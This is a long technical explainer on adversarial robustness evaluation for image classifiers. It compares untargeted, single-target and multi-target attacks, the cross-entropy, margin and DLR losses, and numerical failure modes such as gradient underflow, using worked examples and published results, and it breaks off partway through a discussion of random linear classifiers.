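# Untargeted, single-target and multi-target adversarial attacks: how the attack objective changes measured robustness

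## What an attack measures, and the three objectives

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine learning model makes a mistake on it. In the best-known cases, the attacker changes the pixel values of a correctly labeled photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and the classifier gives it a different label. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such changes. Criminals could use one against a working system, but most attacks in the research literature serve as tests. A researcher runs the attack on a set of images and reports the share that the classifier still labels correctly as a measure of its robustness.

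That share depends on the attack as well as on the model. An untargeted attack pushes the image away from its correct class and succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. A single-target attack pushes the image towards one wrong class chosen in advance. A multi-target attack runs several single-target searches, each towards a different wrong class, and succeeds if any of them produces an error.

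### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

A robustness figure is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which defines the changes an attacker may make to the input. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a widely used guide to testing defences, says the threat model should also specify the attacker's goals and knowledge. In most work on worst-case robustness, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and may move the input x to any point x′ within a distance ε of it. The usual distance for images is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is typically 8/255, so each colour value on the scale from 0 to 255 may change by up to 8. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers face no such limit, but they defend it because it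 is precise and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly at every point of the allowed set, including the original input. The set has too many points to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and even if each could change only by a whole number from −8 to +8, there would be 17³⁰⁷² combinations.

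An attack searches for errors instead of checking every allowed perturbation. Finding an error proves that the model is not robust on that image, but a failed search may have missed an error that exists. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compare this with a mathematical proof that no error exists, which gives a lower bound but is much harder to obtain. They add that the upper bound may be useless if the attack is weak. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, call one attack stronger than another when it finds errors more often, so under a fixed threat model the stronger attack gives a lower measured robust accuracy.

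For a few models, we have both a proven lower bound on robust accuracy and upper bounds from attacks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to make such a lower bound provable. The attacks gave estimates of 96.84%, 95.32%, 94.88% and 93.97%, and the proven lower bound was 93.32%. All four estimates are valid upper bounds, but running only the first attack would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least 2.87 percentage points.

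Results from several attacks combine in a simple way. Count an image as broken if any attack broke it, and take the share that survived all of them. In symbols, let r(a, x) be 1 if the classifier is still correct on image x after attack a, and 0 if not. The combined estimate is

mean over x of [ min over a of r(a, x) ],

and it can never exceed the estimate from the best single attack, min over a of [ mean over x of r(a, x) ]. An extra attack can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse. Since every 0 stands for an actual error, the combined figure is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a tighter one or at worst an equal one. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting it, though they remark that the best single attack often comes very close to it. On the digit classifier it did: the union of the four attacks was 93.96%, one image in ten thousand better than the strongest attack alone.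 On a CIFAR-10 defence that Xiao and colleagues published in 2020, the strongest of the same four attacks left 20.44% and the union 18.50%.

The same method works for attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error instead of fixing ε beforehand. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) take the smallest change that any attack in a large pool has found for each image, and treat it as the tightest available estimate. The estimate still misses any error that every attack in the pool misses, and without a proven lower bound we can't know how many of those remain.

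### How the search works

The success criterion is the rule that decides whether an attack has worked, for instance "the classifier's label is wrong". It has only two values, and changing a few pixels slightly nearly always leaves the value the same, so it doesn't show a search which changes help. Attacks therefore maximize a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the logits (the scores a classifier gives each class before it turns them into probabilities). Common choices are the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, and the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit.

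The standard way to climb is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the basic test of robustness. (It goes uphill on the loss, despite the name.) For an ℓ∞ threat model it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the allowed set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the input. For each pixel value, its sign tells whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
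3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the allowed set. Any value that has drifted more than ε from the original returns to the limit, and any value outside the valid pixel range returns to the edge of that range.
5. Check the success criterion. If the classifier is still correct, go back to step 2, up to a set number of iterations.
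6. If the run ends without an error, restart from a new random point.

Steps 2 to 4 make up a single update,

x(k+1) = Proj[ x(k) + α · sign( ∇L(x(k), y) ) ],

where y is the correct class, L the surrogate loss and Proj the return to the allowed set. The surrogate loss appears only in the update. Whether the attack has succeeded is a separate question, which step 5 settles with the success criterion.

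Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final cross-entropy losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better points. However, a rare error could still lie where the cross-entropy loss is ordinary, and an attack using a different loss might find it.

An attack's settings also affect the measured robustness. For the Mądry group's digit classifier, a public leaderboard listed 89.62% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps and 50 restarts. Gowal and colleagues kept those two numbers, tuned the rest of the attack and got 89.03%. Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size, the most troublesome setting, and leaves the user to set only the number of iterations. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed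 set, and adds some momentum from the previous move. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving while the step size stayed the same. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found.

### Two meanings of "targeted"

The word "targeted" describes two different things in this literature, and they pull the robustness figure in opposite directions.

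A target can describe what the attacker needs. Carlini and Wagner define a targeted adversarial example as one that the classifier assigns to a particular class t, so any other wrong label is a failure. Carlini and colleagues give malware detection as a case where only one kind of error may matter: a malicious program that passes as benign is a breach, but a false alarm on a harmless program may be of no interest. Including the target in the success criterion makes the attacker's task harder, so fewer attacks succeed and the model appears more robust.

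"Targeted" can also describe how the search moves. Scionis and colleagues run targeted searches in which the loss pushes towards class t, but they accept any misclassification because the target only guides the search. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted method runs PGD towards each wrong class in turn, and they call it an untargeted attack with an alternative surrogate loss. The success criterion is still any misclassification. Running several such searches gives the attacker more ways to cause a misclassification, so the model may appear less robust.

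A sentence such as "the model keeps 60% accuracy under targeted attack" is ambiguous unless the author states whether any error counts as a success for the attack or only a prediction of the target class. In the definitions of untargeted, single-target and multi-target attacks given at the start, any error counts, and a target only affects the loss that the attack optimizes.

### Why perfect searches agree

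If every search found an adversarial example meeting its objective whenever one existed, untargeted and multi-target attacks would measure the same robustness.

Take an image x with correct class y, and call a wrong class t reachable if the classifier assigns t to some point in the allowed set. Any such point is an error. Conversely, at any error in the allowed set, the classifier assigns a class other than y, so that class is reachable. An error therefore exists exactly when at least one wrong class is reachable, so a perfect untargeted search and a perfect multi-target search over all wrong classes succeed on the same images.

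The argument carries over to the losses. Write z_t(x′) for the logit of class t at x′. The margin loss takes the largest of the gaps z_t(x′) − z_y(x′) over all wrong classes, and a perfect untargeted search maximises that over x′. A multi-target search maximises each gap over x′ separately and then keeps the largest. The order of two maximisations does not affect the result:

max over x′ of max over t of [ z_t(x′) − z_y(x′) ] = max over t of max over x′ of [ z_t(x′) − z_y(x′) ].

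*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for any classifier, if this maximum is above zero, the point that attains it is an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists.

A "perfect" attack here must be perfect at meeting the success criterion or maximising the margin loss, because Robey and colleagues show that an attack can maximise cross-entropy exactly and still miss an error. Suppose there are ten classes and the allowed set includes two points. At the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.11 and every other class has 0.10 or less, so the classifier is right. At the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, so the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy is about 2.2 at the first point and 0.7 at the second, so an attack that maximises it will choose the first point over the second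 and miss the error.

Even a perfect search towards a single class t can fail on an image where the model is vulnerable, because some other class may be reachable when t is not. The search can miss errors, but any error it finds is real, so the measured robust accuracy is equal to or higher than the true value.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A classifier labels 100 pictures of cats correctly, and the possible wrong classes are dog, fox and rabbit. Within the allowed changes, an attacker can make the classifier label images 1 to 30 as dog, images 21 to 40 as fox and images 36 to 45 as rabbit. We assume that each search finds exactly the images that can reach its target.

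| Search | Images broken | Reported robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Towards dog only | 30 | 70% |
| Towards fox only | 20 | 80% |
| Towards rabbit only | 10 | 90% |
| Average over the three targets | 20 | 80% |
| Union of the three targets | 45 | 55% |

The three counts add up to 60, but ten images appear under both dog and fox and five under both fox and rabbit, which leaves 45 distinct images. The true robust accuracy is therefore 55%, and a perfect untargeted search would give the same figure. Picking a random target for each image gives 80% on average, an overestimate of 25 points even with a perfect search. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three ways of summarising attacks over all targets, by the easiest, the average and the hardest. The easiest-target summary counts every image that can reach at least one wrong class, so it also gives 55%. This classifier would score 100% by the hardest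 target, because no image can reach all three wrong classes.

A single-target search does somewhat better than the table suggests when any error counts, since a search for "dog" sometimes produces "fox". The bias can still affect comparisons between models. In 2018 Xie and colleagues used randomly chosen targets to attack two classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and measured higher robustness for a network with added "denoising" blocks than for the plain version. Gowal and colleagues searched towards several likely wrong classes per image and found the two about equally robust. They suggest that attacks can reach fewer classes per image on the denoising network. If so, an attack with a random target would usually fail, even when it could have reached a different wrong class.

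All remaining disagreement between untargeted and full multi-target attacks arises because real searches are imperfect. If a multi-target attack finds an adversarial example for an image where an untargeted attack found none, the untargeted search failed on that image. The model does not have a separate robustness to each kind of attack. Carlini and Wagner described untargeted attacks early on as a more efficient but often less accurate way to attack every class and keep the closest result.

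Carlini and colleagues recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which is in use. They write that an untargeted attack is in theory strictly easier, but that targeting each of the N − 1 wrong classes sometimes gives better results than one untargeted run. They explain that many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, and these are not exact inverses. Their checklist puts this advice under "special-case pitfalls", which they expected to matter in only a smaller fraction of evaluations.

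## Untargeted losses and how they fail

Untargeted attacks differ mainly in the surrogate loss they maximise. Most use cross-entropy, the margin loss or the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. The three give robust accuracies within a few percentage points of each other on many models, but on others the measured robust accuracy is almost 80% with one loss and 40% with another.

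### The three losses and their gradients

Write z_i for the logit of class i, y for the correct class, and p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j) for the probability the classifier gives class i. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the input. The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y).

A step along this gradient lowers the logit of the correct class and raises those of all the wrong classes, each in proportion to its current probability. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that this lets the search explore several directions but makes it hard to concentrate on the best one.

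The margin loss, which many papers call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, involves only two classes. If m is the wrong class with the highest logit at the current point, then

M = z_m − z_y

∇M = ∇z_m − ∇z_y.

At each step, the attack tries only to raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong class, m, relative to that of the true class, y. If another wrong class overtakes m during the search, the next step uses that class instead.

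The DLR loss divides the margin by another gap between logits. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z_π1, z_π2, z_π3 and so on,

DLR = −(z_y − z_m) / (z_π1 − z_π3).

While the classifier is correct, y comes first and m second, and the loss lies between −1 and 0. It turns positive only when the classifier makes an error. Writing a, b and c for the three highest logits, the gradient at a correctly classified point is

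∇DLR = [ (a − c)∇b − (b − c)∇a − (a − b)∇c ] / (a − c)².

It raises the runner-up and lowers both the correct class and the third-place class. The split of the downward push depends on the gaps between the three classes. If the correct class is far ahead and the other two are close together, nearly all of the downward push falls on the third-place class instead of the correct one.

Each loss also has a targeted form for a chosen wrong class t. The targeted margin loss is z_t − z_y. The targeted cross-entropy loss is log p_t, and its gradient raises the logit of t and lowers all the others, including those of the other wrong classes. Adding it to the untargeted cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, gives the targeted margin loss, since log p_t − log p_y = z_t − z_y. Xie and colleagues point out this identity for the case where t is the runner-up.

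The targeted DLR loss of Croce and Hein needs a new denominator as well:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2).

With the old denominator, the loss for a target in third place would be −(z_y − z_π3) / (z_y − z_π3). This equals −1 as long as the ranking stays the same, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. Averaging the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator avoids this. The targeted DLR loss therefore needs at least four classes, while the untargeted one needs at least three.

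### What happens when the logits change scale

Suppose a classifier gives three classes the logits (10, 0, −1), and the first class is correct. A second classifier always gives exactly one tenth of those logits, here (1, 0, −0.1). The two classifiers assign the same label to every input, so their true robust accuracy is identical. Their losses are not:

| | Logits (10, 0, −1) | Logits (1, 0, −0.1) |
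|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.99994 | 0.59 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.000062 | 0.53 |
| Margin loss | −10 | −1 |
| DLR loss | −0.91 | −0.91 |

Attacks depend on the gradient of the loss. Dividing the logits by ten also divides their gradients by ten, so the margin loss gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size but keeps its direction, while the DLR gradient is unchanged.

The cross-entropy gradient changes in both size and direction. The two wrong classes together have a probability of 0.000062 under the first classifier and 0.41 under the second, so even after the division by ten, the push away from the correct class is about 660 times stronger. The direction changes because the ratio of the push toward the second class to the push toward the third falls from 2.7 to 1.1.

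### When the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero

As a classifier becomes more confident, p_y approaches 1 and every weight in the cross-entropy gradient approaches zero. PGD under an ℓ∞ threat model can still use these small gradients because each step depends only on their sign, so a gradient entry of 10⁻²⁰ moves a pixel value as far as an entry of 1. But if the computer rounds the entry to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the pixel value does not move.

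Most neural networks run in 32-bit single precision, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by 104 or more, the exponentials for the wrong classes are too small to store, and every component of the computed gradient is zero. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-Point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) identifies this underflow, together with ordinary rounding, as a fundamental reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness.

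Underflow does not explain every case, as Yu and Xu note, because many models have much smaller logit gaps. In a two-class model where the correct class's logit is 20 higher, the wrong class has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision can store. The correct class's probability is 1 minus that amount, which rounds to exactly 1 because the nearest single-precision number below 1 is 6 × 10⁻⁸ away. The computed gradient therefore keeps the term that raises the wrong class's logit but loses the term that lowers the correct class's logit.

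Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects PGD, using a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and attacked each version with 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, at ε = 0.031. On 1,000 test images, they recorded the robust accuracy and the share of gradient entries equal to zero. All four versions make the same decisions, so any difference in measured robust accuracy must come from the attack. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate.

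In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD on the same network with several losses. The network still classified 79.12% of the images correctly when the attack used cross-entropy, close to its 81.30% accuracy on unperturbed images, but only 40.07% when the attack used the margin loss.

A model's gradient can be exactly zero even if nobody has tried to make the model robust. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 empty bubbles that each classifier labelled correctly. At the first step, the gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images on a standard 20-layer network, for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the empty ones on a small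 three-layer network, and for no images on a linear classifier.

Mahmood and colleagues traced the zero gradients to the last layer. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the vector that has 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the predicted probabilities for a correctly classified input round to exactly (1, 0), the difference is (0, 0), and the gradient stays zero as it is multiplied by the weights of each earlier layer. They attribute the rounding to both single precision and TF32, a faster number format that graphics processors use for convolutions and that keeps 10 binary digits of a number's fractional part instead of single precision's 23.

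Adding over 400,000 ambiguous marks to the training set also reduced the zeros on the 20-layer network from 1,000 to 179, though the small network still had 498. The researchers avoided the problem by modifying the DLR loss, which originally needs a third logit that a two-class model does not have. They describe their version as an untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's loss.

### Rescaling the logits during the attack

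If logits are too large for cross-entropy, the attack can rescale them. Yu and Xu's loss divides the logits at each step by the current gap between the two highest. The attack treats this gap as a constant when computing the gradient. For example, the logits (10, 0, −1) become (1, 0, −0.1), as shown in the second column of the table above.

Yu and colleagues looked for the best scale instead of fixing the gap at 1. They multiply the logits by a factor c, which gives the top class a probability of p₁(c). Until an untargeted attack succeeds, the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes is proportional in size to c(1 − p₁(c)). The largest possible relative error is the largest rounding error divided by that size, so the best c maximizes c(1 − p₁(c)). The gradient becomes small if c is very large, because p₁ approaches 1, and also if c is very small, because c scales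 the gradient directly.

The best scale depends on all the logits, so the attack recomputes it at every step. With two classes, it gives a scaled gap of about 1.28, not far from the fixed value of 1. This is consistent with experiments on fifteen CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ threat model, where the optimised scale never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points compared with the fixed one.

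Both rescaled losses did better than plain cross-entropy on all fifteen networks. The optimised version lowered measured robustness from 79.12% to 40.12% on the Atzmon network, and by 0.6 to 3.2 points on the other fourteen. On five other models, for the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, it lowered measured robustness by at most 0.3 points, and on one of them it made no difference.

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller numerical errors. This explanation is convincing for the Atzmon network, where the gradient was zero. It is less certain for the gains of two or three points elsewhere, because rescaling also changes how much weight the cross-entropy gradient gives each wrong class, and would do so even in exact arithmetic. Running plain cross-entropy in 64-bit precision would help separate the two explanations.

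Logits can also be too small. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) examined 19 CIFAR-10 networks and found two whose logits were all close to zero. Neither network gave any class a probability above 0.51, whereas the most confident predictions of the other 17 came close to 1. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that with such small logits, the loss changes too little from one step to the next. Another difficulty follows from the gradient formula, because cross-entropy pushes towards all nine wrong classes about equally when their probabilities are nearly equal.

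On one of these networks, by Jin and Rinard, robust accuracy was 52.34% under APGD with cross-entropy. Rescaling the logits to a fixed range before computing the loss lowered it to 18.29%. However, logit scale can't be the only reason weak attacks fail on this network, because robust accuracy was still 47.78% under APGD with the margin loss, whose signed step does not depend on scale.

### When the two terms of the margin loss conflict

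The gradient of the margin loss is the sum of two terms, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the correct class's. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang et al., 2020) shows that an attack can fail when these terms point in opposite directions and one is much larger than the other.

Their illustration has a single input value x, which starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −2 and +2. The only errors lie towards −2. The wrong class's logit rises to the left, but near the starting point, the correct class's logit falls more steeply to the right. If the wrong class's logit had a slope of, say, −1 and the correct class's a slope of −3, the margin loss (wrong minus correct) would have a slope of +2. The attack would go right and end at +2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that only raised the wrong class's logit would have gone left and succeeded.

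An image has thousands of input values, and the two terms may conflict on some and agree on others. To measure the imbalance, Ma and colleagues take only the input values where the terms have opposite signs and split them into two groups by which term is larger. They add up the absolute values of the margin gradient within each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means neither term dominates.

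Several published defences had much higher ratios than either an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. On four of these defences, PGD succeeded on more images when it maximised only the runner-up's logit than when it used the full margin loss, even though it used less information. With standard adversarial training, the same change made the attack weaker.

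This observation led to margin decomposition, an attack that maximises the two terms separately before maximising the full loss. The table gives the robust accuracy Ma and colleagues measured for the four defences and for standard adversarial training, using untargeted attacks with 100 steps per run.

| Training method | Cross-entropy (PGD) | Margin | DLR (APGD) | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
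| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 52.87% | 45.07% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 51.82% | 42.16% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 61.50% | 46.36% | 39.39% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 50.54% | 39.91% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.49% | 51.22% | 44.70% |

All four defences appear far more robust than standard adversarial training when attacked with cross-entropy or the margin loss. With margin decomposition, three of the four are less robust than standard adversarial training, and the fourth scores only 0.37 points higher.

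The first three methods in the table use label smoothing, which trains the network to spread part of its probability evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this flattens the gradients of the wrong-class logits. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but fell slightly under margin decomposition, from 44.70% to 44.54%. With label smoothing, an ordinary network with no robustness appeared to gain 10.86% under PGD but stayed at zero under margin decomposition. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) also analyses label smoothing as a potential cause of gradient masking in adversarial training.

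DLR does much better than the margin loss on these models, and its gradient may explain why. Label smoothing draws the wrong-class logits together, so the gap between the second and third logits is small. DLR's gradient weights the correct class's logit by this gap, so it would give little weight to the term that dominates the margin loss.

More computation does little to solve the problem. Ma and colleagues ran PGD on 1,000 images with 100 restarts of 400 steps each, and robust accuracy on the adversarial interpolation model fell only from 72.48% to 70.70%. Adding momentum raised robust accuracy to 73.25%. They conclude that the misleading gradients cover wide regions of the allowed set, so random starting points rarely avoid them.

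The usual checks for gradient masking don't detect it either. A model with masked gradients often resists even an attack with no limit on the size of the change, but here such an attack succeeded on every image. Another warning sign is a one-step or gradient-free attack that beats PGD, but none did on any of the four defences. Randomly sampling 100,000 points around each of 1,000 images also found no errors that PGD had missed.

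The imbalance ratio is only a rough warning. The defence MART had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training but kept 51.50% accuracy under the margin decomposition attack, 11.6 points more. The ratio describes the gradient at the original image and can fall during the attack.

### How the losses compare across many models

Croce and Hein tested all three losses on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using APGD and six fixed-step versions of PGD. Each attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows the average robust accuracy under APGD and under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

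| Loss | APGD | PGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.00% | 54.84% |
| Margin | 49.46% | 50.42% |
| DLR | 48.53% | 50.47% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowers the estimate by four to five points, while replacing PGD with APGD lowers it by one or two. DLR lowers the estimate about one point further than the margin loss does under APGD, but no further under PGD.

These averages combine many small differences with a few very large ones. Taking the best result over all versions of the attack, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model, but never more than 5 points better. They therefore call the two losses comparable but recommend DLR because its failures are milder.

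Schwinn and colleagues' results on 19 networks show the same pattern. APGD gave a lower robust accuracy with the margin loss than with DLR on 16 of them, usually by less than one percentage point. But on the Jin and Rinard network, robust accuracy was 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with DLR. The margin loss would therefore be a slightly better choice for testing a typical adversarially trained model, but relying on it to test an unfamiliar defence could overestimate robustness by much more.

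Cross-entropy still beat both alternatives on four of the 19 networks, although it came last on most of the others. It also did better than DLR on all six models with randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested. These defences add randomness to the classifier's output, so the same image may get different labels on different runs. An attack that barely crosses the decision boundary may therefore fail on the next run, but maximising cross-entropy pushes the probability of the correct class as low as possible.

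Croce and Hein found only marginal differences between the losses on models trained against ℓ₂ perturbations, whose overall Euclidean size is limited. No loss helps much if the model's gradients carry little information. For example, the 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues makes the classifier discontinuous. Its accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy, but 20.44% under an attack that uses no gradients.

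### Ending in the same few wrong classes

The margin and DLR losses push the input towards the wrong class that currently scores highest, and cross-entropy gives that class the largest weight among the wrong classes. Each step tends to widen that class's lead over the other wrong classes.

Schwinn and colleagues attacked their 19 networks with untargeted APGD on the DLR loss and recorded which wrong classes the networks predicted. Averaged over the networks, 60% of misclassified cars were labelled as trucks, 45% of planes as ships, 44% of dogs as cats and 40% of frogs as deer. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would give each about 11%. The confusion mostly ran both ways within a pair. Some pairs, such as cats and dogs, look alike, while others, such as planes and ships, merely tend to share a background.

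Some images were also much easier to attack than others. Excluding two networks with negligible robustness, the remaining 17 all misclassified the same 2,471 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and all classified another 3,319 correctly. Birds, cats, deer and dogs dominated the misclassified group.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that attacking so few classes limits the success of untargeted attacks. The counts alone do not prove this, because they cover only the attacks that succeeded. If an attack can make a model misclassify a picture of a car as a truck, robust accuracy is the same whether or not it could also have made the model choose frog. Concentrating on a few classes limits success only where the search kept pushing towards an unreachable class while another was within reach.

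Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss called Jitter to encourage more variety. It rescales the logits, replaces cross-entropy with the Euclidean distance between the classifier's output and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the output at every step. On the Jin and Rinard network, rescaling and the new distance lowered robust accuracy to 18.13%, and adding the noise lowered it to 7.54%. Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 networks, but on 16 of them it beat the best of the three standard losses by one percentage point or less.

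Noise only makes the search more likely to try another class. Naming the class in the loss tests that class more directly. When Croce and Hein compared targeted with untargeted DLR on their CIFAR-10 models, the targeted attack was stronger on all but one model.

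## Why a separate search for each wrong class can find more errors

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues takes the same kind of gradient steps as ordinary PGD and doesn't need more of them, but it aims each restart at a different wrong class. If a classifier's logits are linear functions of the input, this attack finds an error whenever one exists, while ordinary PGD can miss it. Neural networks are not linear, so the practical value of this result depends on how close to linear they are within the small region the attacker may search.

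### The MultiTargeted algorithm

For a wrong class t, let d_t(x′) = z_t(x′) − z_y(x′) be the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class. The attack runs as follows:

1. Choose a wrong class t.
2. Pick a random starting point in the allowed set.
3. Run PGD for K steps with d_t as the surrogate loss.
4. After each step, check the classifier's label. Any label other than y counts as a success, even if it isn't t.
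5. If the run finds no error, start again from a new random point. After N restarts with the same t, move on to the next wrong class.

With C classes and N restarts per wrong class, the attack makes up to N(C − 1) runs. Gowal and colleagues compare it with ordinary PGD using the same total computation. On a ten-class dataset, for example, they compare 180 restarts of ordinary PGD with 20 restarts for each of the nine wrong classes. When a dataset has hundreds of classes, they target only the top-ranked ones.

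Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues described an earlier version in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). It searches towards every class and returns only the image whose untargeted loss is best for the attacker. With the margin loss, keeping only that image doesn't change the measured robust accuracy, because its margin is positive exactly when at least one of the searches found an error.

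### A one-dimensional example

Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a linear classifier that has three classes and a single input value. The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce the situation in that example. The original input is 0, the attacker may move it to any x between −1 and 1, and the two wrong classes have the logit differences

d₁(x) = 0.9x − 1

d₂(x) = −1.2x − 1.

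Both differences are −1 at the original input. The highest value d₁ reaches is −0.1, at x = 1, so class 1 never scores higher than the correct class. Class 2 does when x falls below −0.83, and its lead is 0.2 at x = −1. All the errors therefore lie in the narrow strip between x = −1 and x = −0.83.

The margin loss is the larger of d₁ and d₂. It equals d₁ to the right of 0 and d₂ to the left, and it rises with distance from 0 on both sides. If PGD starts to the right of 0, it climbs to x = 1 and stays there, where the classifier is still correct. If it starts to the left, it climbs to x = −1 and finds an error. A uniformly random start lands on each side half the time, so two restarts succeed with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%.

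MultiTargeted instead uses one of the two runs on d₁ and the other on d₂. The run on d₁ may fail, but the run on d₂ climbs to x = −1 from every starting point, so the attack always succeeds.

Cross-entropy does slightly better than the margin loss here because it also depends on the wrong class that currently has the lower score. Its lowest point is at x = 0.14 instead of 0, so 57% of random starts lead to the error, and two restarts find it 81% of the time.

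More restarts help, but sometimes slowly. In a second example from Gowal and colleagues, only a small range of starting points leads to the error, so two restarts succeed 25% of the time. Each restart therefore has about a 13% chance of success, and 20 restarts would still miss the error about 6% of the time. MultiTargeted needs two runs here too.

### Why the margin loss has false peaks

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The maximum of several linear functions is convex, and the margin loss of a linear classifier is such a maximum. Convex functions are easy to minimise because every local minimum is also a global one. But an attack maximises the loss, and a convex function can have several local maxima of different heights at the edges of the allowed set.

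A single logit difference has no false peaks if the classifier is linear. Let w_t be the gradient of class t's logit. The gradient of d_t is then w_t − w_y at every point, so the uphill direction doesn't depend on the starting point. Under an ℓ∞ threat model, and ignoring the limits of the valid pixel range, the highest value that d_t can reach is

d_t(x) + ε · ‖w_t − w_y‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. In the example above, this gives −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 for class 1 and −1 + 1.2 = 0.2 for class 2. The two classes start equally far behind, but only the second gains ground quickly enough.

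Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, solve the corresponding problem for ℓ₂ perturbations. The smallest change that makes the scores of class t and the correct class equal has length (z_y − z_t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖₂. They describe the numerator as the distance to cover and the denominator as the speed.

When ordinary untargeted PGD maximises the margin loss of a linear classifier with signed steps, it ends where a search for one particular wrong class would have ended. Each step raises the logit difference of whichever wrong class currently scores highest, so the margin rises until no step can raise it further. Apart from ties, this happens only when the search has reached the point that is best for one wrong class and that class still scores higher than the other wrong classes. The random starting point determines which class that is. If that class cannot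 overtake the correct one, the run fails unless the search reached a misclassified point along the way.

To see how often this matters, Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers. As in the example, the input was the number 0, which the attacker could change to any value between −1 and 1. They drew the weights and biases uniformly from −1 to 1 and took the class with the highest logit at 0 as the correct one. An input counted as attackable if some value in the allowed range gave a wrong class a higher logit than the correct class.

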